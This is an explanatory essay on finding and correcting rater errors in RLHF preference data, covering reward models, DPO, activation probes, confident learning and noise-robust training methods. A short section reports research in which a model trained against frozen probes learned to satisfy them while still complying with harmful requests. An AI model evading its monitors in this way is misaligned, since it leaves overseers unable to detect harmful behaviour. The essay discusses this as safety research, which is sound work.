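# Using Model Internals to Find Rater Errors in Preference Data

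## How preference data trains a model and where an audit fits

Preference data record which of two responses to the same prompt a rater judged better. Developers use them to teach language models qualities that no program can check, such as clarity or tact, a practice usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some of the judgements are mistaken, and a model learns from those as readily as from the rest. One remedy is to audit the data before training by flagging labels that are probably wrong, using statistics, a second model's scores or a model's internal activations, and then removing, flipping or re-judging them. A more direct proposal is to compute the training reward itself from a model's activations. The central question here is whether auditing gives most of the benefit of that proposal with less risk that the model learns to defeat the detector.

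### From a comparison to a score

Each item of preference data is a comparison, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks the better one. The rater who supplies the label may be a person or an AI system. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the common interfaces, in which raters see two responses side by side and answer on a scale, such as a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Developers usually then reduce the answer to a binary label, "chosen" and "rejected", so a slight preference (a 4 on the eight-point scale) counts as much as a strong one (a 1).

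The label also only ranks the two responses against each other. Both may be wrong, and the chosen one may be less wrong, so a detector of false statements cannot by itself identify wrong labels.

Human comparisons are expensive. Lambert gives half a million dollars over about six weeks as an example of a smaller contract, and many teams use AI raters instead. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, developers took the chosen responses from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a version with 0.6 billion, so the label is determined by which model wrote the response. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites earlier findings that human raters agree 76% of the time on summaries and 73% on general instructions. It also reports that public datasets contain from about 10,000 to 300,000 comparisons. Paying experts to re-judge them all would be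 too expensive, so an audit begins by flagging which comparisons to check.

To turn labels into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a number r and sets the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B at

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where σ, the logistic function, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the scores matters. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the model expects raters to choose A about 82% of the time.

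A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a score r for a given prompt and response. Training minimises the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the dataset. In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the label favours A and 1.70 if it favours B. Each label moves the scores in proportion to one minus the probability that the model gave to the labelled winner. That quantity is 0.18 for a label favouring A and 0.82 for one favouring B, so here a label that contradicts the current scores moves them about four and a half times as much as one that agrees with them.

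Errors can still cancel out if they are random. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets at random, and the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. The predicted probabilities moved towards one half without crossing it. In the example, flipping 30% of labels at random lowers the share favouring A from 82% to 63% and shrinks the fitted gap from 1.5 to about 0.5, but A stays ahead. Random flips cannot test for systematic error, which most raters make on the same kind of comparison. Most labels then favour the worse response, the gap changes sign, and collecting more labels only makes the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

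### From scores to a trained policy

The language model in training is called the policy. In the classic recipe it writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This is on-policy training, because the policy learns from responses that it generates as it goes. The quantity to maximise is

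average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy and π₀ a frozen copy of its starting point. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. In practice developers estimate it by sampling responses from π and averaging log π(y) − log π₀(y), the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give to each response y. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. When the policy pursues the reward too far, the results can be strange: Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and ends in a wildly wrong answer.

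The exact solution to this objective is a policy that gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β). If the starting model is equally likely to write two responses, and their reward gap is 1.5 as above, the trained policy favours the higher-scoring response by about 4.5 to 1 at β = 1, 20 to 1 at β = 0.5, and more than three million to 1 at β = 0.1. A lower β means more optimization pressure, so training more strongly favours responses that score well, whether or not they have the property that the designers wanted the score to track. If the gap of 1.5 came from wrong labels, training still favours the higher-scoring response by the same ratios.

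Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective by a shorter route. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train on preferences with a simple classification loss and no reinforcement learning. The derivation solves the formula for the best policy backwards. The reward of a response equals β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and since that term is the same for both responses it drops out of the Bradley–Terry gap. What remains is the loss

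−log σ( β · log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β · log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) )

which contains no separate reward model. The policy's own shift in probability serves as the reward. Each comparison enters the update with a weight that grows as the policy's implied ranking departs from the label, so a wrong label pulls hardest on a policy that already ranks the pair correctly, just as it does in a reward model.

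Standard DPO is off-policy, meaning that it trains on responses collected beforehand. Preference data is also loosely called "on-policy" when its responses come from the same family of models as the policy. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning slightly outperforms DPO in controlled comparisons, but that many developers use DPO anyway because it is simpler. A variant called conservative DPO assumes that a fixed percentage of labels is wrong and adjusts the loss to allow for this, whereas an audit tries to identify which labels are wrong. Because the audit takes place before either kind of training, its output can be used equally well to train a reward model or to run DPO.

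### Activations, probes and detector rates

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, which is a word or part of a word. These numbers are the model's activations, or internals. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of each token's activations, averages these sums over the tokens, adds a constant, and applies σ to get a score between 0 and 1. The probe flags any text whose score exceeds a threshold. Training on labelled examples sets the probe's weights without changing the language model. Running a probe takes very little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway.

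A commenter on the essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* remarks that a reward model with a linear output layer is basically a probe on the last layer of a network. The main difference is that training a reward model normally also changes the layers below the output layer.

A detector's true positive rate is the share of bad items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of good items it flags by mistake. Its precision is the share of flagged items that are bad. Lowering the score threshold for flagging tends to catch more bad items but also flag more good ones. A detector with a good overall score can still miss many bad items when the threshold is set to keep false positives low. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by AI agents that use tools, includes a linear probe for falsified reports with an AUROC of 0.979, which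 means that a random positive example outscores a random negative one about 98% of the time. The probe caught 56.8% of the positive cases at a 2% false positive rate, but only 18.9% at a 1% rate.

Precision also depends on how common wrong labels are. Suppose a detector with a true positive rate of 56.8% and a false positive rate of 2% is run over 10,000 comparisons, of which 1,000 have wrong labels. It would flag 568 wrong labels and 180 right ones, a precision of 76%. If only 200 labels were wrong, it would flag 114 wrong labels and 196 right ones, and precision would fall to 37%. Flipping every flagged label would then introduce more errors than it fixed.

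This is why an audit uses an adjudicator, a more reliable and more expensive judge who sees only the flagged comparisons. Kramár and colleagues used a similar arrangement to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probe settled the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to a full language model. Together, the two made fewer errors than the language model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. They also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. An auditor should expect the same problem when a probe trained on one kind of comparison is used on another.

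### Internals before, during and after training

To audit preference data before training, the auditor runs a model over a fixed set of comparisons, reads its activations and marks suspect labels. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related method that searches a preference dataset for concepts that separate chosen from rejected responses, so that developers can decide which of them the model should learn. This method covers more than rater errors, which are labels that raters would withdraw if they were informed and attentive. For example, raters may sincerely like flattery that a developer doesn't want to teach the model.

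The same reading can instead supply the reward during training. Bhalla and colleagues show that a developer with a score s for an unwanted concept can either filter out the comparisons that the concept explains or replace the reward r with r − λs, where λ sets the strength of the correction. With an internal reward, the policy produces new responses after every update, and the detector scores each one. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to use such a score. The score can change only which responses training reinforces, or training can also differentiate through the score, which directly changes the activations it is computed from.

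After training, developers can use internals to monitor the finished model, as Google does with the probes it has deployed on Gemini. An internal reward can make this monitoring less reliable, because a negative result from a probe used in training may mean either that the behaviour is gone or that the probe can no longer detect it. Some safety researchers therefore want to keep internals out of training altogether and reserve them as a held-out test. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* describes this concern but argues for doing the research anyway. The first results are mixed. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a model learned to satisfy frozen probes while still complying with harmful requests, but probes that the researchers kept updating remained effective.

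### The argument for auditing

The case for using internals on the labels has four premises, which the later sections test:

1. Many disputed labels are errors and not differences of taste.
2. A model's internals or scores show which labels those are.
3. People can correct the flagged labels without handing the whole judgement to the model.
4. A detector that someone uses only on labels is under less optimization pressure than one that supplies the reward.

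The conclusion is that auditing keeps most of the benefit of an internal reward at less risk.

An agreement rate of 73% doesn't show whether the first premise is true. Raters who disagree may have misread something, or they may want different things from a response, in which case "correcting" a label replaces one group's values with another's. The second premise depends on the detector's accuracy, which is hard to measure because nobody has a perfect list of errors. The third premise rules out letting the detector overwrite every label it flags, because the dataset would then record the model's predictions, including any mistakes the model shares with the raters.

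The fourth premise claims that an audit puts less optimization pressure on the detector than an internal reward does. The responses in a preference dataset already exist when the auditor runs the detector, so they cannot change in reaction to it. A policy trained on an internal reward can adapt to the detector, and it gets a new score for every attempt. An audit still leaves some pressure, because training on audited labels optimizes the policy against a reward model, or against the implied reward in DPO, and whatever the detector missed is still in the data.

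The conclusion also depends on a comparison that is missing from the premises. An audit can only correct judgements of responses already collected, while an internal reward can score responses no rater has seen. Auditing therefore keeps most of the benefit of an internal reward only if most of that benefit comes from correcting rater errors.

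## Which disputed labels are errors and which are differences of judgement

The case for auditing depends on many disputed labels being errors. A label is disputed when another judge, human or model, would have marked the other response as better. This can happen because the rater made a careless mistake, most raters make the same mistake, people want different things, or neither response is good. An auditor has to tell these cases apart because only some disputed labels can be corrected.

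### Slips, shared errors, tastes and hopeless pairs

A slip is an isolated mistake by a rater who was inattentive, misread the prompt or clicked the wrong button. In one example from Anthropic-HH, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful or the more harmless of two responses, a user asks what to buy their dog for Christmas. The label favours a response that suggests talking with the dog to find out what it needs over one that recommends a large dog bed and some toys. The rater would presumably withdraw that label on a second look.

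Systematic errors are mistakes that most raters make, though more information or care would correct these too. Suppose one response confidently gives the wrong year for a treaty, the other gives the right year with some hedging, and few raters look it up. Ten raters may all pick the wrong answer, and their agreement makes the label look reliable.

More information does not resolve differences of taste or standards. Another user in Anthropic-HH wants more things to do in San Diego. One response recommends Legoland and the zoo, the other recommends shopping and craft beer, and the better answer depends on the visitor. Raters can also see the same qualities in a response but apply different standards. When a user asks when Black Friday sales start, one response says it depends on the business, and the other says they generally don't start until November. Some annotators called both answers good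 and others called both bad.

Sometimes both responses are bad. One user asks whether to rob a neighbour's house late at night, and both responses give advice on how to do it. The rater must still pick a winner, so the choice is more or less arbitrary, and flipping the label would be just as arbitrary.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) makes its main distinction between annotation errors, which have invalid causes such as sloppiness, misunderstood instructions or a faulty interface, and "human label variation", which is legitimate disagreement. Whether a label is an error can depend on the instructions. If the guidelines tell raters to prefer the shorter of two equally accurate answers, a rater who picks the longer one has made an error, but without that guideline the same choice is a matter of taste.

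### A second look at Anthropic-HH

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how common these cases are by running eight reward models from the top of a public leaderboard over Anthropic-HH. All eight models gave the rater's preferred response the higher score on 37.07% of comparisons, four to seven did on 37.16%, one to three on 18.66%, and none on 7.11%. All eight agreed with the rater on only 22% of the harmlessness comparisons, against 42% of the helpfulness comparisons.

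The paper's appendix lists Anthropic-HH among the training data of at least five of the committee's eight models, although the committee was meant to consist of models that had not been trained on it and so were less likely to have learned its errors. Models tend to agree with labels they were trained on, so this committee probably flags too few labels as disputed, and it is least likely to flag errors that recur throughout the dataset.

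A committee can also be wrong, so three annotators re-judged 40 comparisons from each of the four groups. They could answer that one response was better, that both were good or that both were bad, and they explained their choices. The more reward models supported a label, the more often the annotators did too. The researchers then looked for the causes of trouble in three sets of cases and arrived at six sources of unreliability. Yeh and colleagues give these shares:

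| Source of unreliability | No reward model agreed with the label, and most annotators opposed it | Most annotators called both responses bad | Annotators failed to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria, such as a quick answer or a precise one | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
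| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both responses | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Each column adds up to 100%, so the 64% is a share of the coded cases, in which the annotators had already overruled the label. It is not a share of the whole no-agreement group. It is also not the share of all mistakes that fall in that group, although the paper describes it that way in one sentence. The six figures in the column are consistent with 21 mislabelled comparisons out of 33. Those 21 would be about half of the 40 comparisons that the annotators saw. If so, wrong labels that the committee unanimously rejects make up nearly 4% of Anthropic-HH. This estimate has a wide margin of error because it is based on 40 comparisons.

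When annotators disagreed with one another, subjective questions, criteria and thresholds accounted for 94% of the cases and mislabelling for 2%. Disputed labels are therefore errors about half the time when the whole committee rejects them, but rarely when the dispute is an ordinary disagreement between people. The paper's headline figure, that over 25% of the dataset is unreliable, combines both kinds of dispute.

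Yeh and colleagues used these findings to derive a cleaning rule that needs no further human work. It flips every label in the no-agreement group. It removes the harmlessness comparisons whose labels only one to three models supported, about 8% of the dataset, because both responses in them are often bad. It keeps everything else, including most differences of taste. The researchers call the rule source-aware, but it sorts comparisons by votes and never identifies the source of a particular dispute, so it also flips some labels that reflect taste or rank two bad responses.

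To test the rule, the researchers used DPO to train one copy of Llama-3-8B on the original data and another on the cleaned data, then had GPT-4o compare the two models' responses to 100 prompts. The model trained on cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time with DPO, and 71% to 73% of the time with three other training methods. These figures include ties, so they don't show how often it won. A ninth reward model, from the same leaderboard as the committee's eight, gave the responses of the model trained on cleaned data an average score of 7.32, against 5.30 for the model trained on the original data. However, a cruder rule, which flips every label that three or fewer committee models supported, led to a score of 7.40. That rule must override many differences of taste, yet the score was no lower, perhaps because the scoring model shares the committee's tastes. Such a score therefore can't show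 that a cleaning method corrected errors and left tastes alone.

The paper also reports that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%. But the researchers tested each model on its own dataset's test set, so the 83% was apparently measured against cleaned labels, some of which came from the committee. If the test set has the same mix as the whole dataset, a model whose predictions always matched a unanimous committee's would gain seven percentage points from the flipped labels alone. Removing contested comparisons from the test set would also make the test easier. The rise is therefore weak evidence that cleaning produced a better model.

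### Raters who disagree with themselves

Raters sometimes disagree with themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many answers in preference data express no stable preference. In PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot responses, they found 44 cases in which a rater scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

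The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, in which the rater has no opinion but answers anyway. They classed 14 as constructed preferences, which a rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out. For example, one rater gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one reflected a real but unsettled view. An auditor can drop a non-attitude label but cannot correct it, because the rater has no opinion for a corrected label to reflect.

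Ghafouri and colleagues then asked how removing inconsistent raters affects majority verdicts. They used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. For each rater, they divided the variance of the ratings within a topic by the variance expected in a random selection of that person's ratings, and they treated a lower ratio as more consistent. On average, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts as 13.2 points more harmful than the other half did.

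The paper's headline result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but this figure appears to add together two smaller ones from the appendix. In simulated panels of five, 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) changed verdict when only the more consistent half of the raters took part, and 11 (7%) changed when only the less consistent half did. Filtering here also means dropping half the raters. The ratings concern single prompts, so the result doesn't carry over directly to choices between two responses.

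It is also doubtful that the new verdicts are more accurate. Li and colleagues chose prompts that range from benign to dangerous. A rater who judges mainly by topic, and marks everything about weapons as harmful, gets a low ratio, while one who judges each request by its severity gets a ratio near 1. Neither rater is confused. Filtering by this ratio also removes many of the more lenient raters, so their view is less represented in the data. The filter doesn't single out a social group, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predict inconsistency. They leave open whether the filter would improve a reward model.

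Raters can also defend labels they never gave, so asking them whether they stand by a label doesn't settle whether it was an error or a difference of judgement. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of responses and then justified their choices. In 200 cases, the justification page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading saying they had selected it. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. One had chosen an explanation that connects the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. After the swap, they defended the other response as "specific and accurate", although it calls Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun.

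People will defend a label they never gave, which complicates the definition of rater error as a label the rater would withdraw if informed and attentive. An adjudicator should therefore judge the comparison without seeing the earlier label. Some conflict will remain even then. Wu's participants matched the existing labels in Anthropic-HH only 56.1% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

Wu also found that wrong labels do the most damage on close comparisons. Flipping the 30% of labels with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal that a reward model learned, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Taste and error are also hardest to tell apart on close comparisons, so an auditor who confuses them there can do real harm.

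### Errors that most raters share

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes one way systematic errors might arise. Raters who work under the same stressful conditions may drift in the same direction, so that their labels partly reflect their own state. If those conditions last, checks on agreement between raters would not detect the drift. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to test and does not show that it happens.

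A preference for flattery is easier to measure. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far each response endorsed a claim made by the user, and whether the claim deserved endorsement. They covered Anthropic-HH; Chatbot Arena, where users of a public platform vote between two models' responses; and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. They measured the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic-HH, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

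Much of that preference is harmless. When the user's factual claim was valid, raters were right to prefer agreement, and the gap was between 14 and 15 points in the first two datasets. The preference is a problem in some kinds of comparison. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, the gap reached 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, which means that the more agreeable response won at least 62% of the comparisons in which the two differed. The gap for such claims was only 3.4 points in Anthropic-HH and was slightly negative in Community Alignment.

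These votes are less clearly errors, since people who vote on answers to their own questions may sincerely like to hear that they were right. The contrast between the datasets also suggests that the choice of raters and the wording of the task matter a great deal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore recommend using more representative annotator pools, and auditing and reweighting the kinds of comparison in which users most need correcting.

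There is less evidence on raters preferring confident falsehoods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey text, lists a bias towards fluent wrong answers among the known problems of preference data and recommends fact-checking and expert labels. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which pairwise comparisons tend to favour the more assertive response. Neither source reports how often raters prefer a confident false answer to a correct one, which an auditor would need to know to estimate how many such labels to expect.

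### The objection from pluralism

Xu and colleagues object that treating disagreement as error erases minority views. They cite a finding that raters disagree on over 30% of examples in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of those cases. At a disagreement rate of 30%, error would explain the dispute in fewer than 8% of all examples. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) classifies the causes of disagreement, which include answer length, formatting, personal taste, and whether and how a model should refuse a request. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to curate preference data for reward models, reports that even trained annotators kept meeting pairs too ambiguous or subjective to judge with confidence.

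Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, note that developers usually reduce split votes to a single majority label, which can lead to "preference collapse", where the trained model all but ignores the minority. An audit that mistakes minority preferences for errors can make this worse. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a short answer and 40% a long one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this split implies a reward gap of about 0.4. With β at 0.1, a policy that starts out equally likely to write either answer comes to favour the short one by about 58 to 1. If a detector then flags half of the minority's labels as errors and the auditor flips them, the split becomes 80 to 20, and the ratio rises to about a million to one.

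Defenders of auditing can reply that auditors need not flag every dispute. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, which comes from human or methodological mistakes, from signal, which comes from raters' beliefs and experiences. It also places labelling tasks on a spectrum of subjectivity. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical test of whether a task fits a single shared truth better than a separate truth for each rater. An auditor could flag only disputes at the objective end of the spectrum, such as those over false statements, faulty arithmetic or whether a response ignores the question. Where raters differ in taste, the auditor can leave the labels alone or, as Fang and colleagues do, train on the share of raters who preferred each response.

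This reply answers most of the objection, but it has two problems. First, a factual mistake in the winning response doesn't make the label wrong, because a rater can notice a small inaccuracy and still prefer the clearer explanation. The adjudicator therefore has to establish that the response contains a mistake and that the mistake should have changed the choice, which depends on how the instructions rank accuracy against other qualities. Second, the restriction to checkable facts does not address some of the most serious bias. The 23-point preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena concerns moral and interpersonal claims, which no auditor can look up, so a developer who wants to correct it has to decide openly which view the model should learn.

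## Confident learning and other statistical estimates of label error

The simplest way to flag suspect labels uses only the dataset itself. An auditor trains a model to predict the labels, then flags the ones it predicts badly. This works better when the errors are random than when they follow a pattern that the model can also learn.

### How confident learning picks its suspects

The best-known method of this kind is confident learning. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) developed it in *Confident Learning* for ordinary classification, where each item belongs to one of several classes, and released it as the software package Cleanlab.

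The auditor first needs a predicted probability for each item from a classifier that was not trained on that item's label, because a classifier can memorise a wrong label during training. Cross-validation provides these out-of-sample predictions. Northcutt and colleagues split the data into four parts, train on three and predict the fourth, and repeat until every part has predictions.

Each class then gets a threshold, the average probability the classifier gives to that class on the items labelled with it. Classifiers are often overconfident about some classes, and the average adjusts for this because a class with inflated probabilities gets a higher threshold.

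The method next fills in a table of counts called the confident joint, with the given label in the rows and the probable true class in the columns. An item counts towards a class if its probability for that class reaches the class's threshold. If an item reaches more than one threshold, it counts only towards the most probable of those classes. If it reaches none, the method leaves it out.

In an example with eight comparisons between a response A and a response B, four have the label A, and the classifier gives them a P(A) of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. The other four have the label B, with a P(B) of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. Each label's threshold is the average of its four numbers, which is 0.65 in both cases. The first three A labels reach A's threshold and count as correct, as do the first two B labels for B's threshold. The fourth A label has a P(B) of 0.8, which reaches B's threshold, so the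 method flags it as a B mislabelled as A. The last two B labels have a P(A) of 0.4 and 0.6, so they reach neither threshold and aren't flagged. A simpler rule that always picks the more probable class would also flag the last B label.

The confident joint now has counts of 3 and 1 in row A, and 0 and 2 in row B. Calibration scales each row to sum to the number of items with that label, so row B becomes 0 and 4. Dividing the counts by the total of eight gives an estimate that 12.5% of the labels are wrong, all of them Bs labelled A.

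Finally, the auditor ranks the suspect labels, for example by the probability of the given label minus the probability of the most likely alternative. For the flagged item, this margin is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The auditor can also use the calibrated estimate to decide how many items to take from the top of the list.

### What changes for comparisons

Northcutt and colleagues assume class-conditional noise, so the chance of an error depends only on an item's true class. With photographs, the true class helps predict which wrong label an item will get. People are more likely to mislabel a leopard as a jaguar than as a bathtub. In the image dataset ImageNet, the method estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the label "projectile".

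A comparison has only two classes, "the first response is better" and "the second response is better". Many datasets store the chosen response first, so an auditor has to shuffle the order to stop the classifier from predicting every label from position alone. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, suggest ordering each pair by a hash, a number computed from the text of the responses without reference to the label. After shuffling, the two classes differ only in position, so they have the same error rate and, in a large dataset, the same threshold. The confident joint then reduces to a single overall flip rate. If the auditor instead keeps the order in which raters saw the responses, a habit of picking the left-hand response would appear as a higher error rate in one class.

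The choice of suspects therefore depends only on the classifier. If the classifier is a Bradley–Terry reward model, a threshold of 0.65 corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.62, so confident learning flags every comparison in which the rejected response outscores the chosen one by at least that much. The method provides a principled cut-off, but its only evidence that a label is wrong is the model's disagreement with it.

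Northcutt and colleagues prove that confident learning can find every error exactly, even with somewhat inaccurate predictions. The proof assumes class-conditional noise, which is unrealistic for comparisons. If every label has the same 20% chance of being wrong, an ideal classifier gives the better response a probability of 0.8 in every comparison. The threshold is then 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the method flags exactly the wrong labels. But in real data, raters agree almost unanimously on some comparisons and split evenly on others.

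### When the chance of an error depends on the item

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two comparisons. In one, a user asks to reschedule something for 10 AM and one response changes the time to 2 PM, so hardly any rater will get it wrong. In the other, one response offers practical help and the other offers sympathy, and raters disagree. *CleanRM* assumes that even the second comparison has a true answer and that labels that disagree with it are noise. Most statistical methods make the same assumption, so they count differences of taste as errors.

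Let p be the probability that a rater who makes no mistake prefers response A, and ε the chance that this particular label is flipped. Then

P(label favours A) = (1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p)

This is one equation with two unknowns. Suppose 27% of labels favour A. It could be that 27% of raters prefer A and nobody made a mistake (p = 0.27, ε = 0), or that everyone would choose A on reflection and 73% got it wrong (p = 1, ε = 0.73). The labels look the same in both cases. *CleanRM* notes that noise rates for individual items generally cannot be identified from noisy labels alone.

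Even an auditor who knew the true reward gaps could not be sure whether a given label had been flipped. Luo and colleagues consider a test for a flip in one label, where the prior probability of a flip is 50%. The best possible test errs with probability 1 / (1 + e^|d|), where d is the true gap. At a gap of 1.5 that is 18%, because a careful rater also picks the lower-scoring response 18% of the time. To recover every flip, the gaps have to be about as large as the natural logarithm of the number of comparisons. For 10,000 comparisons that is about 9.2, and few real comparisons have a gap so large that a careful rater would pick the lower-scoring response only about once in 10,000 times.

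### Correcting for errors without finding them

If the goal is a better model, the developer may not need to know which labels are wrong. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the training loss for an overall flip rate ε. Write L(chosen, rejected) for the DPO loss on a label as given and L(rejected, chosen) for the loss if the label were reversed. Robust DPO (rDPO) minimises

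[(1 − ε) · L(chosen, rejected) − ε · L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

When the flips are random and occur at rate ε, this loss equals on average the ordinary DPO loss on clean labels. In the earlier example with a reward gap of 1.5, the losses were 0.20 for a correct label and 1.70 for a wrong one. With ε at 20%, they become −0.30 and 2.20. Four correct labels and one wrong one then average (4 × −0.30 + 2.20) / 5 = 0.20, the same average as five correct labels under the ordinary loss. Conservative DPO adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it, which makes the policy less confident but doesn't remove the bias.

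Robust DPO does not identify which labels are wrong. It trains the model more strongly than ordinary DPO to prefer every labelled winner, including the wrong ones, and relies on the correct labels to outweigh the errors. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that this requires about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, where ε is the flip rate. That is 2.8 times as many at a 20% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%. The developer also has to know ε, which they suggest tuning by cross-validation.

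Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, with 40% of the labels flipped at random. A separate sentiment model supplied the original labels and scored the resulting reviews. The average score was 0.99 with robust DPO, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with conservative DPO. Ordinary DPO trained on clean labels also scored 0.99.

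Flips that depend on the item are much harder to correct. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a simple formula based on features such as response length to choose which labels to flip in UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by AI. They then measured how often a small model, Pythia-1B, ranked clean test comparisons correctly. With no added flips, the model trained with robust DPO was right 70% of the time. With 40% of labels flipped, it was right 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and ordinary DPO managed 52%. The same share of wrong labels did almost no harm in the film-review test, although the two experiments also differ in model and task.

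The researchers' own method, FA-DPO, still reached 71%. It estimates a separate flip rate for each comparison and inserts it into the equation for P(label favours A) above. However, its flip model had the same mathematical form as the process that created the errors and used some of the same features. Nobody has that advantage with real raters. Its features also stay the same when the two responses are swapped, so the flip model can learn that raters make more mistakes on long responses, but not that they wrongly favour the longer one.

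### A confidence for each label

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate how likely each individual label is to be correct. Each rater has a reliability η, the share of that rater's labels that are correct. If the current policy gives the labelled winner a probability p of being the better response, Bayes' rule gives a confidence in the label of

w = p · η / (p · η + (1 − p) · (1 − η))

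Training uses expectation–maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first step computes w for each label. The second updates the policy on the loss −w · log p − (1 − w) · log(1 − p), and moves each rater's reliability towards the average confidence in that rater's labels.

Cao and colleagues start with a reliability of 0.9. A label that agrees with a reward gap of 1.5 then gets a confidence of 98%. A label that contradicts the same gap still gets 67%, because when a reliable rater disagrees on a fairly close comparison, the disagreement is probably genuine. Confidence falls below one half only when the policy's reward gap contradicts the label and is larger than about 2.2.

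The formulas imply that RE-PO reverses labels only for a rater who is wrong more often than right, although the paper describes a confidence near zero as turning the update towards the other response. Ordinary DPO pulls towards the labelled winner with a strength of 1 − p, and RE-PO with a strength of w − p, which stays positive as long as the rater's reliability is above one half. For a label that contradicts a gap of 1.5, the pull falls from 0.82 to 0.49. At a gap of 6 it falls from almost 1 to 0.02, so RE-PO effectively ignores labels that the policy strongly contradicts.

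Cao and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with reference answers. After an adjustment for response length, Mistral-7B won 35.5% of the time with RE-PO, 28.5% with ordinary DPO and 28.1% with robust DPO. But the 35.5% came from the best of several settings. Starting with a reliability of 0.75 or 0.99 lowered the win rate to about 31%, so much of the advantage depends on tuning. On MultiPref, which identifies its 227 raters, the method could estimate each rater's reliability, and the win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B. These gains show that the weighting helps training, but not that the labels with low weights were errors.

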